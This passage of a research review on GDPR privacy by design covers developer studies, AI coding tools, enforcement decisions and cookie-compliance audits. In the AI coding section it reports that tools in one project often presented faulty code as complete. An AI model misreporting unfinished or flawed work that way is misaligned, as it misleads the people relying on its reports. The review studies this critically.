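Each group had only ten people, so the differences between groups are uncertain. If every attempt were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 1 of 30 and 7 of 30 about one time in 20, and a gap as large as that between 1 of 30 and 3 of 29 about one time in three. But each developer made three attempts, so the attempts are not independent, and the evidence is weaker than it would be if they were. Horstmann and colleagues call the study qualitative and don't claim that its results generalise. More than half of the participants were recruited through other participants, and a few were students or trainees.

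The low overall compliance rate is more convincing than the ranking of the groups, because it held across three quite different tasks and these developers knew they were being observed. Even with an expert on call, more than three-quarters of attempts were not fully compliant.

The control group also doesn't show what developers would do without a mandate. All 30 developers were recruited in Germany, where the GDPR had applied for years. Any effect it had on their habits would appear in all three groups, so the experiment measures the effect of adding a reminder to the law.

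The study also doesn't capture how working in a company affects developers' choices. Seven participants said that in real life they would raise privacy or security concerns with colleagues or superiors, and one said they would have told the chief technology officer that the advertising feature broke the rules. A real team might have redesigned or dropped the feature. But companies can also make privacy worse. Saha, Stäcker and colleagues interviewed 15 developers for *From Lines of Code to Lines of Policy?* and identified symbolic compliance as an important reason why software does not do what its privacy policy promises.

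No group received a concrete specification, although several developers wanted one. One developer asked for an official example of a lawful backup system, with the steps a developer has to take. The developer who used the chat most wanted more precise instructions from the expert.

### Where developers look for guidance

Developers who don't ask an expert have to find privacy guidance elsewhere. For *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws*, some of the same researchers gave 30 freelancers in 17 countries a description of a fitness app and asked them to list its privacy issues and possible measures. The freelancers worked for ten minutes using only their own knowledge, then ten with the web and ten with ChatGPT, with the order of those two randomized.

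On average, the developers listed 5.2 issues or measures from their own knowledge, 1.8 from the web and 9.9 with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT average is misleading because some developers pasted whole answers into their documents, and one added 74 items this way. The median for ChatGPT was 4.5, slightly below the median for their own knowledge.

ChatGPT pointed out the missing retention period in 24 of the 30 conversations, whereas only eight developers were concerned about it. But it mentioned the sharing of location data in only six conversations. The researchers found that it mostly gave general advice and rarely identified problems specific to the app unless a developer asked about them.

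Developers didn't write down many of the issues they noticed. Twenty-one talked about the app reusing personal data for advertisements and recommendations, which raises the question of purpose limitation, but only one wrote it down. The exercise was short and involved no coding, so difficult programming can't explain the omission. Perhaps they didn't recognise what they had said as a distinct legal problem.

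On the web, 17 developers consulted other companies' privacy policies, while only seven visited government websites. One planned to look for "some famous app" and check whether its policy covered anything they had missed. Edelman described human resources staff similarly copying each other's structures. Copying of this kind can spread policies that are only symbolic.

### Whether AI coding tools do better

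Software teams now also use AI to write production code, so a by-design mandate increasingly has to cover code that no developer wrote. *Many a Little Makes a Mickle* (Liao and Xing, 2026) is the closest test of whether this code protects privacy. Liao and Xing asked three language models and the coding tool Cursor to each write 30 Android apps. The requests described only what each app should do, such as show the weather at the user's location.

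Across the 30 apps, each tool produced between 46 and 59 pieces of code that the researchers considered risky for data minimisation, such as code that asked for permissions too early or fetched more data than the app needed. Nearly half concerned backups. Android can back up an app's data automatically, and the generated apps usually left this on without excluding anything sensitive. Of 9,875 human-made apps, most of them very popular, 46 per cent also allowed backups without any exclusion rules. All four tools handled fingerprints and other biometric data correctly, as the human-made apps did. Liao and Xing infer that the models learned both patterns from existing code.

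The researchers then added coding guidelines to the requests, such as defining specific backup rules and keeping credentials out of backups. The number of risky instances fell to zero for every tool. Because the researchers had written both the guidelines and the test, this shows that the tools can follow concrete rules about known problems, but not that the apps were lawful. An unrestricted backup is a risk but doesn't necessarily breach the GDPR, and removing one person's data from an old backup is a different problem.

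A single general sentence in a request can also have a large effect. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), a study from the compliance-software company Vanta, tested three newer Claude models on four programming tasks. One version of each request did not mention security. The other added a sentence that named no particular safeguard but said the data were sensitive and subject to SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies protect data.

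| Task | Safeguards present without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage tool | 47–50% | 87–100% |
| File upload with names and email addresses | 50–75% | 92–100% |
| Database set-up | 77–88% | 100% |
| Login service | 79–86% | 86–89% |

Without the sentence, two of the three upload programs let anyone download other people's documents, and one of them also listed every user's name and email address. With the sentence, these flaws disappeared, but other omissions remained. No version of the login service included a way to shut down accounts that were no longer valid, so the instructions probably have to name that safeguard.

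SOC 2 is not privacy law, and the study left out the standard's privacy criteria because they deal largely with organisational commitments. It also ran each combination only once and checked the code without running it. Still, the one sentence seems to have had a much larger effect than the reminder in the German laboratory. The two studies scored compliance differently, so the sizes can't be compared directly. One plausible reason for the difference is that a developer who remembers the backups has another hour of work to do, whereas a coding tool can add the extra lines in moments.

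That explanation may not apply to changes in large existing systems. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, took 186 feature requests from open-source projects in which human programmers had introduced security flaws. A coding agent using Claude 4 Sonnet, now an old model, produced working code for 57 per cent of them but secure code for only 11.8 per cent. Adding hints to the request about the likely vulnerability didn't solve the problem. Deleting a user from the health app's backups is closer to these tasks than to writing a small program from scratch, because the tool has to find where an existing system keeps its data.

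General appeals to values seem less effective than concrete rules. *Deception at Scale* (2025) audited AI-generated parts of online shops and found at least one deceptive design in more than half of the parts. Of four user-centred instructions, the most effective emphasised human values and reduced that share by 15.3 percentage points. The models tested were also older, and a deceptive button is a different problem from an unrestricted backup, so the contrast with Liao and Xing's guidelines is only suggestive.

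Companies can put standing instructions for coding agents in a file that the agents read along with the code. According to evaluations cited in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026), agents complied with individual instructions about 80 to 86 per cent of the time. If a file contained ten privacy rules and an agent followed each 85 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would follow all ten in about one task in five, so somebody would still have to check the result. For Privacy International's *Bad Vibes*, an experienced developer used AI tools to build a health app and three other projects. All four had hidden flaws, and the tools often presented faulty code as complete.

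A further difficulty is that some requests, like the one for advertising emails, themselves conflict with the law. *All 12 leading AI models fail EU law checks, study says* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on tests by the non-profit Aithos, which put models through ten scenarios based on the GDPR and the AI Act. All 12 models failed, and some broke the law in up to 93 per cent of the scenarios. The tests covered the models' behaviour, not the code they write, but they give little reason to expect a coding tool to object to such a request when 13 developers did not.

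### Separating the instruction, the expert and the specification

Horstmann and colleagues published the health app's source code and their task descriptions, so other researchers could give the same tasks to coding agents hundreds of times. Those researchers could also give the agents two kinds of help that the laboratory study lacked: a list of testable requirements, and an expert who reads each draft and raises problems without being asked.

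The researchers would then have to repeat the experiment with people, preferably using AI tools as they do at work. They would need about 100 developers in each group, each doing one task, to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing a compliance rate of 10 per cent from one of 25 per cent. Horstmann and colleagues needed four months to recruit 30 developers in total.

The scoring should include problems that the list of requirements doesn't mention. Suppose the app's backups and logs both contain the deleted user's name, but the list covers backups and not logs. If the developers with the list remove the name only from the backups, the list has narrowed privacy to what somebody thought to write down, as critics of the engineers' view fear. An expert who reads the draft might catch the logs, and so might a developer who was only told to comply and had to work out what that meant.

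## How far enforcement reaches the design of systems

In the German laboratory, no regulator objected when developers left privacy problems unsolved. Outside the laboratory, a supervisory authority can investigate such a system, order the controller to change it and fine the controller. Waldman expects authorities to settle for documents, and Rubinstein and Good expect them to struggle to enforce Article 25 as long as it names so few engineering techniques.

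### The first five years of decisions

In a 2023 review for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, Michelakaki and Barros Vale examined 82 decisions by supervisory authorities and ten court rulings. They chose the cases they considered most important from more than 150 decisions that mentioned Article 25, so their sample is better evidence of what authorities can do than of what they normally do.

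The fines they list add up to about €772 million. That total counts the whole fine whenever a decision mentions Article 25, even if most of it was for other breaches. Ireland accounts for €670 million, nearly all of it from two decisions against Meta. In the larger one, only €75 million of the €405 million was for breaches of Article 25. Excluding the other €330 million would cut the European total by more than two-fifths.

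Most authorities hesitated to say which measures would have been suitable. When they did name a technology, it was usually encryption or pseudonymisation, which the GDPR itself mentions. After a sports federation exposed data on 3.2 million people while testing a new system, Norway's authority went further and recommended testing with synthetic data (artificial records that resemble real ones), though it based its fine on other articles.

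Michelakaki and Barros Vale also write that authorities "do not shy away from outlining" appropriate measures, which seems to contradict their finding. The cases suggest an explanation. After a leak, an authority can readily point to the missing firewall or login check but, as Rubinstein and Good would have predicted, it rarely describes how engineers could have built the system to need less data.

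Enforcement decisions support Waldman's prediction less well. A Polish waste company leaked a list of addresses where people were in quarantine. It had written procedures, confidentiality agreements, staff training, alarms and encryption, but the Polish authority found these too general because none of them dealt with an authorised employee who left the list on a desk or photographed it. Finland's authority fined the publisher Otavamedia €85,000 after a seven-month technical error left some people's requests for their data unanswered. It held that the company should have checked regularly that its contact channel worked. The Italian authority fined the energy company Enel Energia €26.5 million over unwanted sales calls and told it to verify its safeguards systematically, so that data protection would not become a "purely paper-based exercise".

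All three authorities examined more than the documents, but each started from a leak or a complaint. A company with equally weak safeguards may never hear from a regulator, in which case its paperwork is enough. The cases are evidence against the claim that regulators defer to documents once they investigate, but they don't show that empty compliance is risky for most companies.

### Acting before anything goes wrong

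The Belgian authority is among those willing to step in early. Belgium's finance ministry required citizens to create a Microsoft account to read tax documents online. The authority held that Article 25 could apply even though the people who complained had refused to create an account, so the site had never processed their data in this way. During the investigation, the ministry let people in without an account, at least as a temporary measure, so enforcement seems to have changed a running system. The authority also fined a medical laboratory €20,000 for putting test results on an unencrypted website, although the laboratory had detected no attack.

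Austria's authority took the opposite view when a citizen complained that a public repository exposed his data. It refused to act because he couldn't show that anyone had improperly looked at the data. Finland's authority only warned a housing company that asked clients for health information, because the company had not yet collected any.

Under the Austrian approach, a company could run a backup system that has no way to reapply past erasures to restored data, and a customer would have little to complain about until her deleted record came back. The duty would then lose most of the preventive value that Bygrave saw in it.

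### What regulators said about particular designs

The decision on Facebook's contact search comes closest to engineering advice. Facebook let people find friends by entering phone numbers or email addresses. Scrapers, who collect data from websites automatically, entered random numbers in bulk and learned whose number it was whenever one matched. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened an inquiry in April 2021, after media reports that data on 533 million users had appeared online. The DPC is the lead regulator for Meta and many other technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland.

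Meta argued that it had followed industry best practice by limiting the rate of searches and employing an anti-scraping team. The DPC replied that the tool could have returned near matches instead of one exact match, and that Meta could have done more to detect bots. With near matches, a scraper who enters a number might get ten profiles and not know which one the number belongs to, while someone looking for a friend would recognise the face.

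The Data Protection Commission (DPC) also objected to the default settings, which made phone numbers searchable unless users changed them, even if users had supplied the number only as a second security check at login. The DPC fined Meta €150 million under Article 25(1) and €115 million under Article 25(2). It announced in November 2022 that it had also ordered specified remedial actions by a deadline.

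Defaults were central to the Instagram decision too. Children could switch to a business account, which for a time had to display their contact details, and new accounts were public unless the user made them private. The DPC reasoned that people can use Instagram to find and follow others without publishing anything, so public accounts were not necessary for the service. It also criticised Meta because its protections against grooming and exploitation dealt with problems after they arose. In 2023 the DPC fined TikTok €345 million, partly because children's accounts had been public by default in 2020. TikTok had made the accounts of under-16s private in January 2021.

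These cases fit the idea that regulators can enforce Article 25 where it is concrete, mostly on default settings, but the Meta token breach complicates it. A token is a coded identifier that Facebook's systems use to identify a user and determine what she may open. In July 2017 Facebook launched a video uploader that created a flaw when combined with two older features. One let a user view her own page as a particular friend would see it, and the other was for birthday greetings. If she used all three together, the software issued a token with full access to the friend's profile, and from there she could do the same with other accounts. In September 2018 attackers automated this and got into about 29 million accounts, some 3 million of them in Europe.

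In *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)*, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) fined Meta €130 million for breaching Article 25(1) by failing to use more appropriate measures in its design. It fined Meta another €110 million for breaching Article 25(2), because the tokens gave far more access than the features required. The DPC thus applied Article 25(2), which reads like a rule about settings screens, to permissions that users never see. If other authorities do the same, the more concrete part of Article 25 will cover a good deal of system architecture.

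The best evidence that Article 25 can be used to tell a good design from a bad one comes from two decisions in 2021 about universities that monitored online exams during the pandemic. Michelakaki and Barros Vale describe both decisions.

| | IT University of Copenhagen | Bocconi University, Milan |
|---|---|---|
| Software | ProctorExam | Respondus |
| Data | Video, sound and screen, only during the exam | Video and details such as the other applications in use, with profiling to flag suspicious behaviour |
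| Storage | 21 days, encrypted | Five years, plus 12 months after any legal dispute |
| Outcome | Compliant, with advice to add a second login check | €200,000 fine and corrective orders |

The Danish university had compared the products on the market and picked the least intrusive. It then configured the software to leave out data irrelevant to the exam, such as search history. Both universities bought their software, so neither had to invent anything. The decisions gave other universities something close to a specification. The Danish one is particularly useful because it describes a design that passed, whereas most published decisions describe only designs that failed.

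In the Hungarian case on emotion recognition, the authority said less about how the system worked. Budapest Bank used AI to analyse recordings of calls to its helpline, estimate how upset the callers were and decide whom to ring back first. In February 2022 the authority found a breach of both parts of Article 25, because the bank had not properly considered the high risks to callers or told them about the analysis. It fined the bank about €700,000 and ordered it to comply. A clearer announcement at the start of each call would have addressed some of that criticism without any change to the software. The findings under other articles, including those on lawful basis and the right to object, gave the bank more reason to change the system itself.

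### What the orders required

A fine leaves the system as it was unless the company decides to change it, so the accompanying order may matter more.

| Case | Fault in the design | Order, besides any fine or reprimand |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook contact search, Ireland, 2022 | Exact matches, and numbers searchable by default | Specified changes by a deadline |
| Facebook tokens, Ireland, 2024 | Tokens with more access than necessary | None |
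| Deliveroo, Italy, 2021 | Staff handling one complaint could see data on other riders and orders | Changes to data minimisation and design, within 60 days |
| Road toll records, Norway, 2020 | No automatic deletion, so records stayed for more than ten years | Deletion of the unnecessary data |
| TikTok, Italy, 2021 | Children could give a false age | A suitable age barrier, with the method left open |
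| Budapest Bank, Hungary, 2022 | Emotion analysis that callers did not know about | Compliance with the GDPR |

The enforcement order against Deliveroo concerned the design of its systems. The company kept orders and communications in separate systems but let staff move freely between them, which defeated the purpose of separating them. The Norwegian order, as the review describes it, required the roads administration to delete a decade of toll records. That helps the drivers concerned, but the records will accumulate again unless the administration also automates deletion.

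The Italian authority reached furthest into system design in its decisions on telemarketing. In July 2020 it fined the phone company Wind Tre €16.7 million, in part because customers found it harder to withdraw consent than to give it and because the company did not check where its sales agents got their data. It also ordered stricter control of the agents. Four months later it fined Vodafone €12.3 million and found that the company's system for running sales campaigns lacked a connection to its system for registering new customers. With that connection, Vodafone could have refused contracts that did not come from a lawful campaign, which would have left rogue agents with little reason to make unlawful calls.

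Michelakaki and Barros Vale don't report whether anyone later checked that these companies had obeyed. An order that leaves the method open, like the one against TikTok, lets the company choose the easiest method that the authority will accept. Leaving the method open may be sensible, but it makes the later check more important.

### Decisions that arrive years later

Facebook removed the function behind the token breach soon after discovering the attack in September 2018. The DPC's decision came more than six years later, in December 2024, which probably explains why it ordered no changes. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, Facebook said it had fixed its contact search tools in September 2019, three years before the decision on them. Instagram began letting business users hide their contact details in 2019, before the DPC opened its inquiry.

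The decision cannot have caused the first repair in any of these cases. Publicity, the attack itself or fear of a future fine may have prompted it. Facebook was also under a US privacy order throughout, which makes it even harder to credit European regulators.

Delay also makes a fine cheaper. Suppose a company sees a 10 per cent chance that a badly designed feature will lead to a €100 million fine. If the fine came at once, the expected cost would be €10 million. If it comes after six years and the company discounts future money at 8 per cent a year, the fine has a present value of 100/1.08⁶, or about €63 million, and the expected cost falls to about €6.3 million. A company that looked only at fines would then no longer spend €8 million on a better design.

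Enforcement is also delayed after a decision. The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) had imposed about €4.04 billion in fines by April 2026, but under Irish law a fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and the DPC can't collect it during an appeal.

Authorities can act faster. In early 2021, the Italian authority restricted TikTok's use of data on users whose age could not be verified, and the Danish authority ruled on exam software while universities were still using it. Large cross-border cases take longer, partly because other authorities have to review the draft decision. The EU has adopted a regulation to speed up these cases, but according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026), it will not apply until spring 2027, 15 months after entering into force.

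### Tinder, Russmedia and the Irish health service

The most recent large decision about a product's design does not involve Article 25. In November 2026 the DPC announced an €11 million fine against the company behind Tinder, the dating app, over its Download My Data tool, which left out some kinds of data without telling users and supplied others only in summary. The European Data Protection Board's *Irish Data Protection Commission fines MTCH EUR 11 million* lists only Article 15, the right of access, as the legal basis.

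The omission is surprising, because a download tool that leaves data out looks like a clear failure to build a right into a system. The DPC may have preferred the narrower article because a breach of it is easier to prove. If authorities often choose narrower articles, counting Article 25 decisions understates how much they enforce good design. The Danish authority also used a different article when a supplier changed the town of Kolding's software and opened the documents in about 400,000 cases to all of the town's 2,400 employees. It treated this as a security breach under Article 32.

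The Tinder decision may not lead to a better tool, either. In *Match fined $10 million for alleged Tinder privacy violations* (2026), Smalley quotes a DPC official who said that such tools "do not need to provide a complete copy" as long as they are fair and transparent about what they provide. Tinder has three months to comply, and could perhaps do so by rewording the screen and offering the full copy through another channel. That would help users but leave the tool as it is. The DPC opened the inquiry in January 2020, almost seven years before the decision. Tinder is now challenging the fine (*Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court*, The Irish Times, 2026).

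The Court of Justice of the European Union has been more specific than most regulators. Its Russmedia judgment of December 2025 concerned a Romanian marketplace where an unknown person had posted an advertisement that falsely offered sexual services in the victim's name. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) makes the operator responsible for personal data in its users' advertisements. Before publication, the operator must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data and verify that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent.

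The Court relied on Article 25, among other provisions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of the European Union issued ruling*. The law firm Bird & Bird's *CJEU's Russmedia decision* adds that operators must have such measures in place as soon as they design the service. The Court reasoned that once an advertisement is online, others can copy it, and the victim may never get it fully deleted.

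An engineer can build and test both checks, so the judgment shows that a court can turn an open-ended duty into something like a specification. The judgment came seven and a half years after the GDPR began to apply. It also reduces privacy in one respect, because a marketplace that used to accept anonymous advertisements must now identify some of the people who place them.

Two decisions on Ireland's public health service show thorough enforcement, although neither rests on Article 25. After intruders filmed medical records in disused hospitals, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) inspected 12 sites to find out whether the problem was widespread. In August 2026, it ordered the service to audit every store of paper files, build a system to trace them, destroy what it no longer needed and regularly test its own retention rules (DPC, 2026). Those orders reach much further into how the organisation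 works than most orders about software. The other decision, in June 2026, concerned a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory, which the hospital had detected in November 2018.

### When courts disagree with regulators

Appeals can overturn a finding as well as delay payment. The Belgian authority found a breach of Article 25 in only one of five cases of politicians who misused personal data in election campaigns. The Brussels appeal court overturned that decision because the authority had not properly justified its €5,000 fine and should have considered that the breaches were not deliberate. The case suggests that an authority has to explain a finding under a vague article carefully, even when the fine is small.

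Courts can also add to the pressure. In January 2023, two German regional courts ruled on claims by Facebook users whose data had been scraped from the site. The Heilbronn court refused compensation, but the Stuttgart court awarded €300 for the default search setting. Germany's highest civil court has since accepted that losing control of one's data can be enough for a claim. At €300 each, a million successful claimants would cost Meta more than the DPC's fine for the same incident. But few people sue over such sums unless someone organises the claims for them.

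### Whether fines change what companies build

Defenders of enforcement can fairly reply that case files are the wrong place to look for its effect on design, because they contain only the companies that fines failed to deter. If a messaging company read the decision on Facebook's contact search and switched its own tool to near matches, no authority would open a file on it. The Upwork interviews lend this defence some support, since most of the privacy experts interviewed named fear of fines as a main motive.

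Meta made the designs at issue before it received any of these fines, so the series is not evidence against deterrence. The token breach took place in 2018 and the scraping in 2018 and 2019, while the decisions date from 2022 and 2024. The same may apply to the Italian telemarketing fines, since they followed one another within 18 months and some of the calls probably predate the first fine.

The Irish health service is a better test. The DPC treated the service's earlier, similar failures with paper records as an aggravating factor, so previous findings had apparently not fixed the problem. But the service is a public body, and its fines go to the Irish government's central fund. Moving money from one part of the state to another is a weak incentive, so a private company might have reacted differently.

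These cases show that enforcement can reach the design of systems. Regulators have examined search tools, tokens and exam software in some detail, and a few have ordered structural changes. The large fines mostly punished flaws that the companies had already fixed. The stronger evidence that enforcement directly changes design comes from smaller, less famous cases, such as the Belgian tax site that dropped its compulsory login during the investigation.

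### Inspecting the same system twice

An authority could find out whether its decisions change systems by inspecting each system when it opens a case, when it decides and a year later, and publishing the results. For a contact search, testers could enter the phone numbers of 1,000 volunteers and count how often the tool reveals exactly who owns the number. The British regulator has done something similar but simpler by checking popular websites for cookies.

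Measuring deterrence requires a comparison with companies that were not fined. Suppose exact matches fell from 90 to 20 per cent at the fined company and from 90 to 30 per cent at its European competitors. A researcher who used the competitors as a control group would conclude that the fine had almost no effect, when it might have changed the whole industry. The control group has to be similar services that do not operate in Europe, and even those may copy a design that European companies have adopted.

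The timing of any change would help to identify its cause. If competitors changed their tools in the months after the DPC published its decision, and their employees discussed the decision in internal messages, that would be strong evidence that it deterred them. If they changed their tools in 2019, when Facebook did, they were more likely reacting to the scraping. Researchers can recover some of this history from old versions of apps, which preserve the default settings. It is much harder to reconstruct what a company's servers did with a phone number in 2019, unless the company kept its own records or an inspector tested the system at the time.

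## What audits and measurements of running systems find

Enforcement decisions mostly concern systems that somebody attacked or complained about. Regulators and researchers can learn about the rest by asking organisations what they do, testing live systems automatically, or comparing companies' behaviour before and after a law took effect.

| Kind of check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
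|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire or audit of an organisation | Missing procedures, vague retention periods, untrained staff | Whether the systems do what the organisation reports |
| Automated test of a live system | What a website sends to a visitor's browser, and whether it obeys her choice | What happens on the company's servers, and why |
| Comparison before and after a law | Whether many companies changed their behaviour | Which legal duty caused the change, and often which data it affected |

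### Asking organisations how they erase data

In the EDPB's 2025 questionnaire on erasure, almost two thirds of the 32 participating authorities rated compliance as "average", and a few rated it "high". They reported seven recurring problems:

- Organisations had no documented, up-to-date procedure for erasure requests (17 authorities raised this).
- Staff had little or no training.
- People got too little information about their right to erasure (13 authorities).
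- Organisations misapplied the exceptions that let them refuse a request.
- They had trouble setting retention periods and keeping to them.
- They left personal data in backups.
- They used weak anonymisation in place of deletion.

Anonymisation can replace deletion if nobody can identify the person afterwards, and some organisations prefer it because they can keep the data for statistics. But several authorities found organisations that had only replaced names with codes or masked part of a record, which can leave the person identifiable. Iwaya's interviewees had made the same mistake. Some large organisations used weaker methods than mid-sized ones.

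Other organisations confused erasure with closing an account. They let users delete a profile or an app but kept the data in their internal systems. One believed that erasure requests did not cover personal data in emails, and many excluded backups without giving a reason.

These results probably make European organisations look better than they are. The authorities contacted 7,943 organisations and received 764 replies. Four of the authorities that contacted the most organisations had response rates between 0.6 and 14 per cent. The EDPB suggests that some organisations may not have replied because they had no procedure or feared an investigation. The "average" rating also isn't based on a common scale, because each authority chose its own organisations and some changed the questions. Only some authorities asked for documents to support the answers. Nine authorities ran formal investigations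 and received replies from every organisation they contacted, but each covered only a few organisations.

Most of the organisations had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, and the small ones among them often had no procedure for handling one. Many lacked even the documents that, in Waldman's account, companies produce instead of protecting privacy. For them the mandate seems to fail at an earlier stage, because no request has prompted anyone to think about it.

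### What crawlers find on websites

Most automated tests of privacy concern cookies, the small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser, often to recognise her later. The rules on cookies come mainly from the ePrivacy Directive, not Article 25. Since 2009 this older EU law has required websites to get consent, as the GDPR defines it, before they store or read information on someone's device, except where the service strictly needs it. This rule is much more specific than Article 25, and an outsider can test a good deal of it with a browser. The tests are therefore good evidence of whether websites follow a specific rule, but only indirect evidence about an open-ended one like Article 25.

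*Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues, 2024) used a crawler, a program that visits websites automatically, to check about 97,000 sites popular in 15 European countries. Where the crawler found a cookie notice, it tried the available options: accept, refuse, close the notice, save the default settings, or do nothing. A machine-learning model then identified the cookies used for analytics or advertising, which need consent.

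The researchers found potential violations on 72.2 per cent of the sites. More than half of the cookie notices gave visitors no way to refuse. Of the sites that offered a way to refuse, 65.4 per cent probably still collected data from visitors who had refused.

The more popular sites were more likely to have a notice, a reject button and a proper statement of purposes, but they were also more likely to ignore the visitor's choice. This is close to what Waldman would predict, because the part that anyone can see looked better than the part that takes a technical test to check.

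Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners*, examined only what the banners displayed. In August and September 2024 they collected data from 254,148 websites in 31 countries, of which 169,901 had a consent banner. To count as minimally compliant, a banner needed accept and reject buttons of similar prominence on its first screen, no pre-ticked optional purposes, and access to more detailed choices. Only 15 per cent of the banners passed. The rate was 28 per cent in Spain, 21 per cent in the United Kingdom and 3 per cent in Slovenia. Actual compliance is probably lower, because a site can show a compliant banner and then ignore the user's choice.

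The most common fault was a missing reject button. Nouwens and colleagues cite four studies in which removing the button from the first screen raised the share of people who consented by 13 to 30 percentage points.

Banners used to be worse, though. Most studies from 2020 found a reject button on fewer than 10 per cent of them, compared with 45 per cent in 2024. Early studies also found purposes ticked in advance on about half of the banners they examined. By 2024, this was true of 17 per cent of the banners that showed such boxes. The GDPR's preamble rules out pre-ticked boxes. The studies used different methods, and some sites may have moved the boxes to a second screen, but websites do seem to change, slowly, when the law describes a particular design.

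### Why consent tools fail

Two thirds of the banners that Nouwens and colleagues found came from consent management platforms, which supply websites with ready-made consent tools. A site's choice of tool explained 17.8 per cent of the variation in compliance, compared with 0.8 per cent for guidance from the national regulator and 0.1 per cent for the site's popularity. A history of fines in the country had no detectable effect, though the researchers warn that records of fines are incomplete and that the result does not prove fines are useless. Of Shopify's banners, 65 per cent were minimally compliant, compared with 4 per cent of Osano's. Some of this difference may arise because companies that care about the law pick stricter tools.

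Tang, Bui and Shin (2025), in *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe*, looked for the reasons behind cookie consent failures. They visited popular English-language websites that used consent tools from OneTrust or Cookiebot, refused every cookie they could and recorded which cookies the sites still used, counting only those that seemed to contain personal information. In October 2024, when visited from Ireland, 86 per cent of the sites used at least one cookie the researchers had refused, and 90 per cent used at least one that the banner did not list. Tang and colleagues caution that these mismatches between banners and sites' behaviour may not all break the law.

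Website developers cause many of the ignored refusals. The consent tool can block a tracker only if the developer has labelled the tracker's script correctly and loads the tool before any other script. Otherwise, the tracker runs even if the visitor refuses it. On *Scientific American*'s website, for example, the researchers refused performance cookies, but Google Analytics cookies still loaded.

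The companies that make cookie banner tools share the blame. They scan a customer's site to list its cookies, but a scan can miss cookies that are set only in certain situations, such as on a page with an embedded YouTube video. They also let site owners compare banner layouts to see which one leads the most visitors to accept.

Even where there is a fairly clear rule and a product that implements it, the mandate can still fail because the product is installed incorrectly or not checked properly. Translating a principle into a technical requirement may therefore not be enough. A site owner who buys a consent tool may assume that the site now complies, much as a manager at the Dutch consultancy assumed that the ERP system did.

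### Storage and trackers before and after the GDPR

A single crawl can't show what a website would have done without the law. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) addressed that question with a large cloud-computing provider's records from mid-2015 to March 2020. It compared firms in the same industry with similar earlier cloud use, drawn from about 37,000 that used data centres only in Europe or only in the United States. The two groups followed similar trends before the GDPR took effect. Two years afterwards, European firms stored 26 per cent less data than comparable American firms and used 15 per cent less computing.

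This is strong evidence that the GDPR changed what ordinary companies do with data, and it counts against the claim that privacy law leaves systems much as they were. The effect appeared in manufacturing and services as well as in software. It persisted when the researchers excluded firms that used web services, so changes to cookie consent don't explain it. It also appeared among start-ups, which seldom have their own servers to move data to.

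The result also doesn't contradict Zhang's experts, who said that companies were not collecting less data. The 26 per cent is a gap between European and American firms, so both groups could have stored more than before. If the American firms' storage had grown by half, for example, the European firms' storage could have grown by 11 per cent and still ended up 26 per cent lower (1.5 × 0.74 = 1.11).

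The provider's records show how many gigabytes were involved but not what the data contained, so we don't know what kinds of data the firms cut. One firm may have deleted old customer files or let its backups expire sooner, while another may have deleted product videos. The sample also excludes multinationals.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to cost. The European firms behaved as if the GDPR had made data 22 per cent more expensive, through security duties, requests from individuals and liability for breaches. The increase was smaller for larger firms. They cite Article 25 as an example of a duty that lets the firm choose the measures, but they can't separate its effect from that of the other duties. A firm that keeps less data to avoid these costs has changed its systems because of the law, but it may not have redesigned anything with privacy in mind.

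The evidence on trackers, which record what people do online, is weaker. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) compares website publishers under the GDPR with a control group, from a year before the law took effect until the end of 2019. The average number of trackers per publisher rose from 16.6 to 22.8 under the GDPR and from 9.3 to 19.4 in the control group. If both groups would otherwise have added the same number, the law prevented about four trackers per publisher. But the control group started with far fewer trackers and may have been catching up, in which case the law prevented fewer.

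The comparison may also understate the effect. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of web tracking, cites research in which websites reduced their connections to outside technology providers after the GDPR, even when they served audiences outside the EU. Some of the control group may have done the same.

Tang and colleagues avoided some of these problems by loading the same websites from different places within about a week. A visitor in Michigan, which has no comparable privacy law, received on average almost 12 more cookies per site than a visitor in Ireland. Each site had the same company and engineers in both cases, so the difference came from something about the visitor's location. The law is the obvious candidate, since the consent tools include a GDPR template that site owners can apply by location. Advertisers may also be more interested in American visitors.

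### How 979 of 1,000 British websites came to pass

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2025) has reported a far better result than any of these studies. It announced in December 2025 that 979 of the country's top 1,000 websites had passed its cookie checks. About 15 months earlier, Nouwens and colleagues had found that only 21 per cent of British banners were minimally compliant. The results differ partly because the ICO and Nouwens and colleagues tested different things.

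| Who tested | Which websites | What a site or banner had to get right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO, by December 2025 | The UK's top 1,000 | No advertising cookies before a choice or without consent, and refusing as easy as accepting | 97.9% of sites passed |
| Nouwens and colleagues, 2024 | Up to 10,000 per country, chosen by national web address | Equal accept and reject buttons, no pre-ticked boxes, access to detailed choices | 15% of banners passed (21% in the UK) |
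| Bouhoula and colleagues, sites popular in March 2023 | About 97,000 in 15 countries | A way to refuse, stated purposes, and no analytics or advertising cookies against the visitor's wishes | 72.2% of sites had potential violations |
| Tang and colleagues, 2024 | Popular English-language sites with certain consent tools | Every cookie listed, and none used after a refusal | At least 96% of sites had a violation in each of eight regions |

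The ICO looked only at advertising cookies, so a site that kept running Google Analytics after a user refused consent might pass its test but would fail the one Tang and colleagues used. Their test is also strict because a single mishandled cookie is enough to fail. A site that sets 20 cookies and has a 10 per cent chance of mishandling each one, independently of the others, has an 88 per cent chance of failing.

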